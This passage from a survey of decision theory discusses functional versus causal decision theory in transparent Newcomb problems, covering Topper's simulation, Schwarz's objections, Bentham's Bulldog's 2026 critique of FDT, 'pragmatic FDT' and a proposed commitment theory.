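Topper's simulation is a version of Greene's experiment with theories. It counts an agent's total winnings, so it includes the effect of the agent's theory on whether it finds a full box. The results therefore can't dissolve philosophical questions about what it means to be rational, as Topper hopes they will. Schwarz already accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but denied that this was the right test. He prefers to ask which theory does better across a wide range of decision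 problems, however those problems came about. Topper's results should therefore not surprise defenders of CDT.

The simulation also can't show which theory of one-boxing is correct. Updateless EDT and updateless CDT would earn the same 9,910 per round as FDT, and so would an agent who followed no theory but had a strong distaste for taking the second box. Schwarz similarly argues that evolution could produce creatures too proud to pay blackmailers without changing how they reason. To design a successful agent for our world, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about other people. That agent would still take both boxes, but Schwarz thinks such choices practically never arise.

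Topper thinks milder forms of transparent Newcomb problems arise all the time, because people can partly read each other's intentions and treat those who seem trustworthy better. In Topper's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver detects lies only 70% of the time. A traveller who would pay loses $300,700 on average, while one who would refuse loses $700,000. This is a good reason to expect evolution to favour trustworthiness. It is weaker evidence that evolution would favour any particular decision theory, since gratitude or a sense of honour would also make the traveller pay.

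### The exchange of 2026

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that FDT can't make anyone rich because it gives almost no advice. Yudkowsky and Soares treat what would follow from a different output as an open problem. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the question has no answer unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent. The post borrows an example from MacAskill, in which a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It might be running a different algorithm, or the same one in a country where the sign means "positive". Nothing physical about the machine seems to settle which.

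In "pragmatic FDT", a reply to this objection, the agent looks for a mapping between the inputs and outputs of its own decision process and those of some other process. It must be able to construct, check and benefit from the mapping. If it finds no such mapping, it follows CDT. The theory doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same. The agent can translate between the two calculators by adding or removing the minus sign, so they are no longer a problem. If a predictor simulates the agent, the agent's choice maps onto the simulation's choice, so the agent one-boxes. If a predictor only checks for a gene that is common among two-boxers, the agent can't map its choice onto the gene, so it takes both boxes.

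This partly answers the charge that FDT has no content. The theory relies on human judgement to find the mappings, but in the transparent problem the description of the predictor makes the mapping clear. This doesn't answer the charge that leaving the thousand is irrational. Pragmatic FDT treats the predictor as another player in a game, who responds to the agent's strategy, and strategies that win overall often lose something in particular situations. Critics judge what the agent does once it sees the million, while defenders judge the strategy. The case for pragmatic FDT includes the admission that the word "rational" doesn't settle who is right.

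Bentham's Bulldog thinks it does settle the matter, because decision theories are about which decisions are wise when they are made, not which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. A commenter on LessWrong called this tendentious and accused Bentham's Bulldog of winning by definition. The complaint is fair if the definition is supposed to show that two-boxing is right, but a defender of one-boxing who defines rational choice as following the best policy also wins by definition.

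The proposal to treat acts like taking Left in Bomb as kept promises avoids this dispute by accepting the critics' use of "rational". It leaves decision theory to cover which choices are rational, and adds a separate "commitment theory" to cover when people should make their future selves choose irrationally. Someone who has resolved to act as she would have committed herself to act can agree with Arntzenius, on seeing a full box, that taking both would be the rational choice, and still leave the thousand out of loyalty to her past self.

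Schwarz's objection about automata applies to this proposal. If the resolution really binds her, she has no decision to make in front of the boxes. Otherwise, she needs a reason to keep it when doing so costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing more. Loyalty to her past self could be that reason, but then she wants something besides money, and a causal agent who valued that loyalty at more than $1,000 would also leave the thousand.

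The resolution also has to come before the prediction to be worth making by causal standards. The answer given in the proposal is that hardly anyone has yet met a predictor accurate enough for this to matter. That may be true of people, but it doesn't help an agent who first thinks of the resolution when the boxes are already in front of her.
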